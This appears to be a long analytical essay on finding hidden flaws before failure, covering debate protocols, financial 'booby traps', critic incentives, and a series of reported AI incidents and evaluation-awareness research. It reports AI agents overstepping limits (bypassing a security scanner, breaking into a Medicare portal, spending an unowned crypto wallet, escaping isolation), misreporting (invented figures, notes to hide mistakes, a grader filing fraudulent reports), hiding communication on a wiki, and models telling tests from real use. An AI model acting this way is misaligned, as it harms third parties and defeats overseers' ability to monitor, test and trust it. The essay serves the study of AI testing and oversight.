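A prover who is right half the time can therefore expect at most about half of what an honest prover is guaranteed. So if the prover must choose a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can, the prover does best by answering almost every question correctly.

The second part holds even if the argument is unstable. The protocol may therefore reject a sound argument whose breakdown is unstable, but a dishonest prover can't gain by presenting an unstable argument. This in effect shifts the burden of proof to the defender, who must find a better-supported argument or lose. For a program, that might mean supplying enough overlapping tests that the case for it doesn't depend on any single test.

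The protocol helps little when every step in a chain is essential. With three levels of ten, training would need on the order of 1,000 debates before the rewards became useful to the AI systems, about as many as with random checks. With a ρ of 4, it would need on the order of 64. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could settle mathematical claims separately with computer-checkable proofs and keep the protocol for less exact evidence.

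The theorem also does not yet provide a working method. It concerns average rewards and does not guarantee that the judge will be right in every debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure for building one, but nobody could run the procedure because it needs the true answers. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims per round, which is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. An earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which left an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error.

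### Whether judges back the right side

A critic who finds an error must still convince the judge that it is one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this in 2026 with 507 people recruited online and eight AI models as judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and the rest with a false one.

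In a comparison group, a single AI expert argued for one statement, which might be the false one, and the judge could ask it questions.

| Judges | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, single expert | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Groups of people, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
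| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The human judges in the debate group started below chance, so about half of their gain only brought them up to it. They had some sense of when they were right. Of those who read a debate, 61% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those among them who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A judge deciding whether to act on a charge could make some use of their own confidence.

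The AI judges in the table were assigned no beliefs, and they probably knew many of the answers from training, which left debate less room to help. In other runs the researchers gave the AI judges true or false beliefs and let them discuss the debate in panels. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6%. In panels of different models these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. These results bear on debate's assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because judges in the identical panels seem to have been influenced more by the majority's view than by which answer was correct.

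The study tested a fairly easy kind of criticism, because the questions depended on facts rather than on long chains of reasoning in which an error could go unnoticed. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. Earlier experiments they review gave mixed results. Debate helped judges when the debaters had read a text that the judges couldn't see, but without such an advantage it was often no better than letting the judge answer alone. In one experiment, training debaters against a weaker AI judge made the verdicts on mathematical questions more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

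### Bad assets that buyers cannot find

In finance, a seller may be able to hide a flaw in a product that buyers can inspect. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) studies a bank that sells many derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on other assets, such as mortgages. The mortgages come in classes, for example loans in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", whose loans always default, while loans in the other classes default half the time. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but the buyers know only roughly how many to expect.

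Each derivative covers many loans from different classes and pays a fixed sum unless too many of them default. If the bank mixed the loans at random, the lemons would be spread thinly and do little harm. But the bank can gain by putting extra lemons into some derivatives.

Suppose, for illustration, that a derivative covers 10,000 loans and pays unless more than 5,150 default. If none are lemons, 5,000 should default, give or take 50, and the chance of no payment is about 0.13%. If 500 are lemons, the expected number of defaults rises to 5,250 and the chance of no payment to about 98%. So a very safe derivative becomes almost worthless when just 5% of its loans are lemons. The derivatives without extra lemons become slightly safer than buyers expect, but this doesn't make up for the loss.

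In the model, every buyer can see which loans are in which derivative, so disclosure doesn't solve the problem. In a network with a line from each derivative to each class it depends on, the tampering is a group of derivatives and a group of classes with too many lines between them, which Arora and colleagues call a "booby trap". A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect it by checking every possible group of classes, because a group so densely connected almost never arises by chance. But with only 1,000 classes and 20 lemons, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups to check.

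There might be a cleverer way to search, so the result depends on what Arora and colleagues call the densest subgraph assumption. Under this assumption, for suitable sizes of the network and the trap, no algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size can tell a random network from one with a hidden dense group noticeably better than by guessing. Nobody has proved this. A shorter account of the work in *Communications of the ACM*, also called *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, describes the assumption as more specialised than P ≠ NP, the best-known conjecture about hard problems. Arora and colleagues say they chose almost the strongest form of the assumption that current knowledge allows, and that better algorithms would reduce the losses they calculate.

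If the assumption holds, derivatives can make hidden information more costly to buyers. Economists had argued that derivatives reduce this cost, because pooling many loans makes it less important which ones are bad. In the model, that is true for buyers who can check for a trap, but those who can't may lose more than if the bank had sold the loans directly.

Real sellers may not need anything so elaborate. According to the *Communications of the ACM* account, the SEC alleged in 2010 that the investment bank Goldman Sachs had worked with a short-seller, who profits when prices fall, to choose particularly bad mortgages for a derivative called Abacus. Two banks that didn't know how Goldman had chosen the mortgages lost almost $1 billion within months. The flaw was in the choice of mortgages, so an investigator could look for evidence of it in records of how Goldman chose them.

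### When the losses do not settle the matter

A failure usually makes a flaw much easier to prove. In the simplest version of the model, every loan in a lemon class defaults, so buyers can identify the lemon classes after the losses and show that some derivatives contained too many of them.

Arora and colleagues then describe a version in which this may not work. Each good class has a default rate between 20% and 80%, and each lemon class between 50% and 80%. Lemons have a higher average rate, 65% against 50%, but half of the good classes fall in the same range as the lemons. The derivatives must also be risky enough that many of the honest ones fail. Buyers then have losses on many derivatives and no obvious way to tell bad luck from tampering.

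This result requires a further assumption, beyond their main one, that finding a hidden dense group is hard in a slightly different kind of network. They call the result somewhat dependent on the model. In this version, buyers may easily see that the network as a whole isn't random but still find it hard to tell which derivatives the seller tampered with. A buyer could then lose money and know that there was a trap, but be unable to identify it.

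The same difficulty arises wherever sound systems also fail fairly often. Suppose that in a bad year a sound product fails 30% of the time and a flawed one 60%. By Bayes' rule, one failure doubles the odds of a flaw. If the probability of a flaw was 10% before, it is now 18%, which would persuade few judges. Raising it above 95% would take eight independent failures among products that either all have the flaw or all lack it. If a shared trigger makes all the products fail at once, those failures may be little more evidence than a single failure. The collapse of a Ponzi scheme, however, is strong evidence of a flaw because the assets turn out to be missing, which bad luck alone would not explain.

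### Changing what the seller may build

Even if buyers can't find a trap, a regulator may be able to stop sellers from setting one. Arora and colleagues suggest changing how a derivative's payment depends on its loans. The trap works because the payment depends on a simple count of defaults, which a fairly small number of lemons can push over the limit. If the seller had to control many more of the loans to change the payment, the trap would have to be so dense that known algorithms could find it. Arora and colleagues showed this only for their simplified model and left the construction of such derivatives to a later paper.

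The computer scientist David Zuckerman responded to their result by saying that requiring sellers to use a certain construction removes most of the problem. A buyer would then presumably only have to check that the seller had used it, which should be far easier than searching for a hidden group.

Arora and colleagues also consider having a trusted public body generate the random numbers that assign loans to derivatives, or making the seller pay a large fine if anyone finds a trap. Both have a drawback, because real sellers must meet other constraints when they choose the loans. A dense group may therefore arise without the seller's knowledge, and a buyer who happened to find it could collect the fine from an honest seller. A fine also deters only tampering that somebody can eventually prove.

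### What the critic gets paid for

Even an honest critic may have good reason to keep quiet about a flaw that is hard to demonstrate. The figures here are hypothetical. Suppose a critic gains 1 for persuading the judge and loses 1 otherwise, in money or in reputation. If a true charge has a 20% chance of persuading the judge, it is worth

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

The critic scores 0 if it reports nothing. After losing points on a few reports that failed to convince the judge, it learns to report only flaws with a better than even chance of convincing the judge. The judge then hears fewer complaints and may take this as a sign that the systems are sound.

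If the judge reduced the penalty for a failed charge to 0.1, the true charge would be worth 0.12. But a false charge with a 15% chance of success would be worth about 0.07, so critics would have a reason to invent charges. When arguments are obfuscated, true and false charges may be equally persuasive, and then any penalty low enough to encourage true charges also encourages false ones. Foster and Young found the same problem with deposits for fund managers, where a deposit large enough to keep out unskilled managers also kept out skilled ones. If the judge accepts charges without proof, anyone can block a competitor's product by saying that it must have an error somewhere.

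Another possibility is to reward the critic according to what happens later. Suppose a critic who registers a charge gains 1 if the system fails within ten years and loses 1 if it does not. If a Ponzi scheme has a 90% chance of collapsing in that time, a charge against it has an expected reward of 0.8, whatever the judge thinks of the evidence. But the reward comes only after investors have lost their money, although a judge who saw many critics registering charges might act sooner. The arrangement also discourages charges about flaws with rare triggers. If the chance of failure in ten years is 5%, a true charge has an expected reward of −0.9, so the critic would do better trying to persuade the judge.

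Part of the trouble is that all of these schemes reward winning. Barnes and Christiano saw this problem in their debates when one side gave a correct probability and the other exaggerated. If a system has a 2% chance of failing, the critic may say 2% while the defender says 0.01%. The system will work 98% of the time, and each time the defender's estimate will be closer to the outcome. Debaters who learn from wins and losses will therefore learn to exaggerate.

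Barnes and Christiano's solution was to score each side by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the critic puts the chance of failure at 2% and the other side puts it at 0.01%. If there is no failure, the critic loses ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. If there is one, the critic gains ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. If the critic's estimate is right, it gains about 0.09 on average, so it can report a small risk honestly without expecting to lose. Somebody still has to wait for the outcome, unless the dispute comes down to a claim that the judge can check at once, as prover-estimator debate tries to ensure.

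## AI systems that passed their tests and failed in use

A critic who senses a flaw but can't name it is unlikely to persuade a company to hold back a product that tests well. In April 2025, some expert testers felt that an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, was slightly off, but the measurements looked good and OpenAI released it. The company started to withdraw the update four days after the release began.

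### The GPT-4o update

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI checks updates in four main ways before release:

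- Offline evaluations are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly concern harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy.
- Expert testers spend time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
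- In an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results with the old one. These users seemed to like it.

The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as the wrong call.

The flaw came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

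The A/B test also measured thumbs-up ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, their approval will both train a model to flatter them and help it do well in the test. Adding more test users would not have corrected this. If, hypothetically, 90% of sycophantic updates please the test users and only 60% of sound ones do, then by Bayes' rule a good result multiplies the odds that the update is sycophantic by 1.5.

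This flaw needed no unusual trigger. Users in the A/B test probably saw the same behaviour as everyone else, so the model was already failing, but the measurements did not detect it. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and was sure of the problem by Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

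A feasible test would very probably have revealed the flaw. Testers could have asked both versions to assess bad plans and mistaken beliefs, then compared the answers. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

It is less clear how much weight the testers' doubts deserved at the time. OpenAI has promised to block future releases over such doubts, even when the measurements look good, but it doesn't report how often its testers have doubts about updates that turn out well. If this happens often, their doubts about this update were weaker evidence than they now appear.

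### The model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model then behaved in ways the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and that the company paused access to it.

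In one incident, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model followed those instructions, got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries used it.

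In another incident, the model found that other systems had solved a problem and that their solutions were private. It tried to obtain them. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it bypassed the scanner and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so.

Both incidents required an obstacle and enough time for the model to work on it. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this model spent an hour getting past the restriction on posting to GitHub. A test that stopped it after half an hour would probably have recorded no breach, and repeating the test a thousand times would have added little. OpenAI had designed its evaluations for models that worked for shorter periods.

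OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That is surely true, but these failures may still have been foreseeable. The AI commentator Mowshowitz praised the company's candour and its decision to take the model offline, but wrote that none of the failures was exactly unexpected.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, cites test results for other models from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of its tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. At a rate of 7.8%, 37 independent runs have a 95% chance of including at least one attempt, so testers who look for a tendency this common can probably detect it in a few dozen runs. However, the figures don't show that OpenAI had such results before it gave staff the long-running model.

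Afterwards OpenAI made new tests out of the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task, because a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. That command did no damage because it timed out, which is a weak reason to rate it as low severity.

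OpenAI gives no dates for the incidents, so nobody outside the company can work out how long they went unnoticed. On 20 July, it reported that limited access had resumed several weeks earlier, with no serious breach since. The same day, according to Forlini (2026), OpenAI traced an attack on another company to its own agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models escaped their isolation during internal tests of hacking skill. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An internal research model working under reduced safeguards was the main one involved.

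The attack doesn't contradict the long-running model's good record, because it took place in separate tests and not during the monitored use by staff. But it does show that a company may learn little about one setting from a clean record in another, even in the same building.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports signs of trouble well before the attack. One team at OpenAI had seen some of them in late May, by OpenAI's account, but they were not apparent to the leaders who handled the response in July. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, where the people in charge heard the doubts and set them aside, the information here seems not to have reached the people who needed it, so a better test alone would not have solved the problem.

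### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. After the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent broke in and opened non-public files.

The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

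The agent was not a released product, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told ITPro, in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, that the activity took place "during an internal evaluation". The case therefore does not quite fit the pattern of a system that passed its release tests and then failed. But the test gave the agent access to real websites, so for the people who ran the portal it was the same as if the agent had been in use.

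The breach resulted from two latent flaws, neither of which would have caused it alone. The agent was inclined to work around a refusal, and the portal, an old system, had a security weakness.

Emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates, in Australian time:

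| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and security coordinators have been told | 92 |

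OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public, where staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. The company told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

The breach went undetected for the 54 days before that because nobody was looking for it. OpenAI found it only when the attack on Hugging Face led the company to review billions of test and training runs. Without that attack, the Medicare incident might have stayed unnoticed in the company's files indefinitely. The Australian government had not detected it either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

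Testers could have staged the trigger safely by copying a statistics website onto a closed network, blocking some of its pages, and asking a question that only the blocked pages answered. They would not have had to guess that a Medicare portal in Canberra had a weakness. OpenAI eventually found the incident by examining records it already held, and it could have done so much sooner.

### How long it took to notice

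After the summer's incidents, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of this kind. The page listed 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later.

In one case from June, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The question of whether this was ethical appeared several times in the model's written reasoning before it went ahead. A second AI model grading the work did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks such lapses may contribute to later incidents. If the grader doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the answer, and training then makes cheating more likely.

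In another case, a model related to GPT-5.6 Sol found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from it to finish a test task, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

OpenAI had published six further cases in September. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that was asked for earnings figures in a California county. It used a stranger's access key without permission, still couldn't get the figures, and made some up. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates for two of the six cases.

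| Case | Happened | OpenAI noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Invented earnings figures | 15 May 2026 | 25 May | 10 days |
| Model told itself to ignore its developers' messages | 18 July 2026 | 9 August | 22 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
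| Payment from the wallet | 26 June 2026 | September | At least 67 days |

In the two quickest cases, people outside the company had a reason to speak up. Millions of users were talking to the flattering model, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew whose agents had carried it out. Nobody complained about the Medicare portal or the wallet. Six cases are too few to prove a pattern, but we would expect these results if failures come to light mainly because they hurt or annoy somebody.

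In the most recent incident on OpenAI's page, from 6 October, one of the company's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. This kind of fault is worse than an ordinary one because it can also hide faults in the models the grader is supposed to check.

### A release that the tests stopped

Tests sometimes find a fault before release. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but shelved the release after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Reuters reported this in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

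The fault resembles those of the long-running model and the Medicare agent, which also took actions they weren't permitted to take in order to finish a task. By September the company had a summer of incidents to learn from, and it had said in July that it was turning incidents into tests. That may be why it caught the problem this time. If so, catching it depended on the earlier failures, which is acceptable when the failures are as mild as an unwanted post on GitHub.

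Because the public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody will know what it would have done. Someone who thinks the company was too cautious can point to the lost revenue and the absence of any harm. The company can answer only with its own test results. When a successful test keeps a model from the public, it also prevents any failures that would have made the test's value obvious to everyone.

### Could anyone have known?

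A flaw can go unnoticed because nobody tested for it, because people discounted the warning signs, or because no available test could have shown it. The fair way to sort the cases is by what testers could have known before the failure, because afterwards people know the trigger and can always write a test that includes it.

| Case | Why the flaw got through | What could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
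| GPT-4o update | Warning signs discounted, and nobody measured sycophancy | Questions that invite flattery |
| Long-running model | Nobody tested for it | Tasks of several hours with obstacles |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Warning signs did not reach the right people | Following up what one team saw in May |
| Medicare portal | Nobody tested for it | A mock website with blocked pages |

None of these cases clearly involves a flaw that no test could have shown. The long-running model comes closest. OpenAI called its failures novel, and a company can't easily design tests for six hours of independent work before it has a model that can do it. But once OpenAI had the model, it could have run such tests before giving staff access. Instead, it in effect used the limited release as the test, on real systems rather than mock ones.

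A failure looks less foreseeable the more specifically it is described. Although nobody could have predicted that an agent would break into a Medicare statistics portal on a particular morning in June, many people could have predicted that an agent trained to finish its task would sometimes work around a refusal. Testing for this behavior requires only the broader prediction, so the unexpected details are a poor reason not to test for it.

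Even a well-designed mock website would reveal little if the model recognised it as a test. These cases give no strong sign that the models did so, since several of them misbehaved during evaluations.

The table does not show that flaws beyond the reach of any test are rare, because a flaw can be entered only after its trigger has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a flaw that would lead an AI to turn on people once it is powerful enough to win. The table would have no entry for that flaw until the year the AI did so, which would be humanity's last.

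### The flaws that are missing from the list

Even for ordinary flaws, a list of known failures is a biased sample. Suppose 100 AI systems each have one latent flaw. Half of the flaws have a 90% chance of being triggered within a year, and the other half have a 1% chance. After a year, a complete list of failures would contain about 45 of the first kind and perhaps one of the second. A reader would conclude that flaws in AI systems nearly always cause failures quickly, although half of them do not.

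Lists of real failures are incomplete because they include only failures that somebody noticed and published. In September 2026 a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, reported that OpenAI's agents had used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a private message board. The agents made more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026). The day after the collective's report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

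People don't always notice the failures that affect them. OpenAI used AI judges to look for breaches of its rules for model behaviour in ChatGPT conversations where the user's mood had worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach, and in some cases the fault seemed imperceptible to the user. A search that starts from unhappy users will also miss any fault that leaves them content, as flattery often does.

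Lists of AI incidents reflect which companies publish reports as well as whose systems fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had an AI agent search public documents for incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply have described more incidents in detail, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Nearly all the cases in this section concern OpenAI, which likewise doesn't show that its systems fail more often than other companies' systems.

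No one can calculate a failure rate from these cases, so nineteen incidents among billions of runs do not show that misbehaviour is vanishingly rare. OpenAI warned that its September cases were examples and not a measure of frequency, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. In one of those cases, models wrote notes telling themselves to hide mistakes from the user. Mediafax reports that monitors found such notes in 2.15% of the summaries they checked from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer would need to read about 140 randomly chosen summaries from Sol to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such note, and about 1,100 from Astra. The improvement is real if the monitors spot the notes equally well in both models, but it also means that a small sample from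 Astra will usually contain none.

The publicly known cases are also biased in the other direction, making testing look less effective than it is. When a test reveals a fault and the developer quietly fixes it, the fault doesn't make the news. GPT-6.1 Astra attracted attention because OpenAI had planned to release it publicly. Nobody outside the companies can say how large this bias is.

The record of incidents for recent months may be incomplete. Of the four June incidents that OpenAI added to its page in October, it had learned of three only in August or September. If later incidents take as long to find, OpenAI would learn of October's incidents in December or January. It may well have fewer incidents now than in May and June, because it has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and has extended its monitoring to all of that activity.

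## Ways to expose a flaw before its trigger arrives

OpenAI discovered several of its agents' break-ins only weeks or months after they happened. To show a flaw before it does harm, a critic can simulate the trigger in a test, estimate from ordinary trials how often a rare failure will occur, or inspect the mechanism. Simulation is the most familiar method. Its well-known weakness, which Volkswagen exploited for years, is that a system can detect the test and behave differently.

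### Volkswagen on the rollers and on the road

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, in the official laboratory test. The same cars emitted far more on the road because their software detected the test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit, depending on the route, and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much as allowed. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit. The Volkswagens passed the tests in a laboratory run by California's regulator.

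The researchers only had to measure the cars in ordinary use and compare the results with those from the laboratory, which they could do without knowing about the software. The BMW also mattered because it showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on real roads.

But the measurements did not explain the difference. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled about 500,000 cars. Regulators tested again in 2015, found the emissions still too high, and refused to approve the next year's diesel models without a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted to the software that September, and about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

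A road test was enough to expose this flaw because normal driving triggered it. The cars were failing on every journey, but drivers didn't notice because nitrogen oxides at that level are invisible. If the software had raised emissions on only one journey in a million, the road test would very probably have measured emissions as low as those in the laboratory.

### Can AI models recognise a test?

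Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the underlying ability to tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Because a question that works well on one model can work badly on another, they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20.

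Each model's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

Part of such a score may come from recognising a writing style. When six models judged one another's records of real use, all of them rated the records written by Claude models as more like real use than the rest. Which model wrote a record accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues only partly corrected for this.

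A model that can pick out a test when someone asks may not think about it otherwise. Companies usually measure spontaneous awareness by having a second AI model search the first one's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, which Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report, show how misleading this can be:

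| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Anyone who looked only at the second row would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether a model's unspoken awareness of being tested could be detected from its internal activity. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to keep the subject out of its reasoning. They then used three families of interpretability tools, which are designed to read internal activity, to predict when the symbol would appear. None was reliable, although the researchers consider this an easier problem than the real one.

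The symbol is an imperfect label. With no special instructions, it appeared in 91% of answers to a standard multiple-choice exam, in 8% of answers to real users' messages, and in none of the answers to a well-known set of harmful requests. This model seems to detect exam questions but miss many safety tests.

Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two kinds of setting, and another in which a model's remarks about being tested had limited effect on what it did. But Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's internal sense of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Test results can also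 be wrong in either direction, because a model may behave well if it thinks someone is watching, or badly if it thinks it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

### How much a test gives away

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, argues that a model could act on any difference it can recognise between a test and real use. A model receives prompts, files and the results of its own actions, but no reliable label marking them as "test" or "use". If these inputs follow the same pattern in both settings, the model will behave the same way on average, whatever its aims. If the pattern differs, a model could behave well whenever the inputs look like a test and differently otherwise. Its test record would then match that of a sound model, and a longer test of the same kind would not tell them apart.

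Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far apart the two settings can be:

|average harm in tests − average harm in use| ≤ B × √(2I)

Here B is the greatest harm that one action can do. I is the mutual information between the inputs and the setting, which measures how much the inputs reduce uncertainty about whether this is a test. If I is 0, there can be no gap. If it is 0.02, the gap is at most 20% of B. From 0.5 upwards the formula allows the largest possible gap and so rules nothing out. (Certainty about which of two equally likely settings one is in corresponds to about 0.69.)

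Weak clues can add up over a long task. If each clue points to the right setting 55% of the time, a majority of 101 independent clues will point to it about 84% of the time.

The formula gives only the maximum possible gap. A model that recognised every test but behaved the same anyway would have no gap. Santos-Grueiro accepts that nobody can calculate I for realistic conversations. The proof also seems to assume that an action does equal harm in tests and in real use, which is often false, since deleting a mock database harms nobody. It is therefore safer to read the formula as a limit on differences in behaviour rather than harm.

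The argument holds even if the model does not scheme. The code that crashed Google's servers received blank policy fields only when it was in use, and it responded to them without recognising anything.

If a model misbehaves because it can tell testing from use, developers might train it to ignore the difference. Ordinary safety training may not be enough, because researchers found in 2024 that behaviour planted in a model can survive it. Santos-Grueiro trained two fairly small open models to discard information about the setting, and the training could suppress the unwanted behaviour in three staged cases. In some runs, though, a simple classifier could still identify the setting from the model's internal activity, and in others the behaviour disappeared and then returned as the training pressure increased.

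### Making the test more like use

The other remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Many companies test their models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a situation for the model being tested. The auditor writes the user's messages and makes up the results of the tested model's actions, such as the contents of a file it opens.

In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried two ways to make tests more realistic in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. In the first, called critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each move. Over two rounds, a copy of the tested model criticises each draft and the auditor revises it. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. The second method runs the tested model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, so that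 it has the instructions and tools it would have in real use.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the tested model one record of a test and one of real use, and asked which was more realistic. The test's "win rate" is the share of such pairs in which the copy chose the test. If the copy could not tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%. Critique refinement gave these results on 149 test scenarios:

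| Model tested | Win rate of ordinary tests | Win rate after critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

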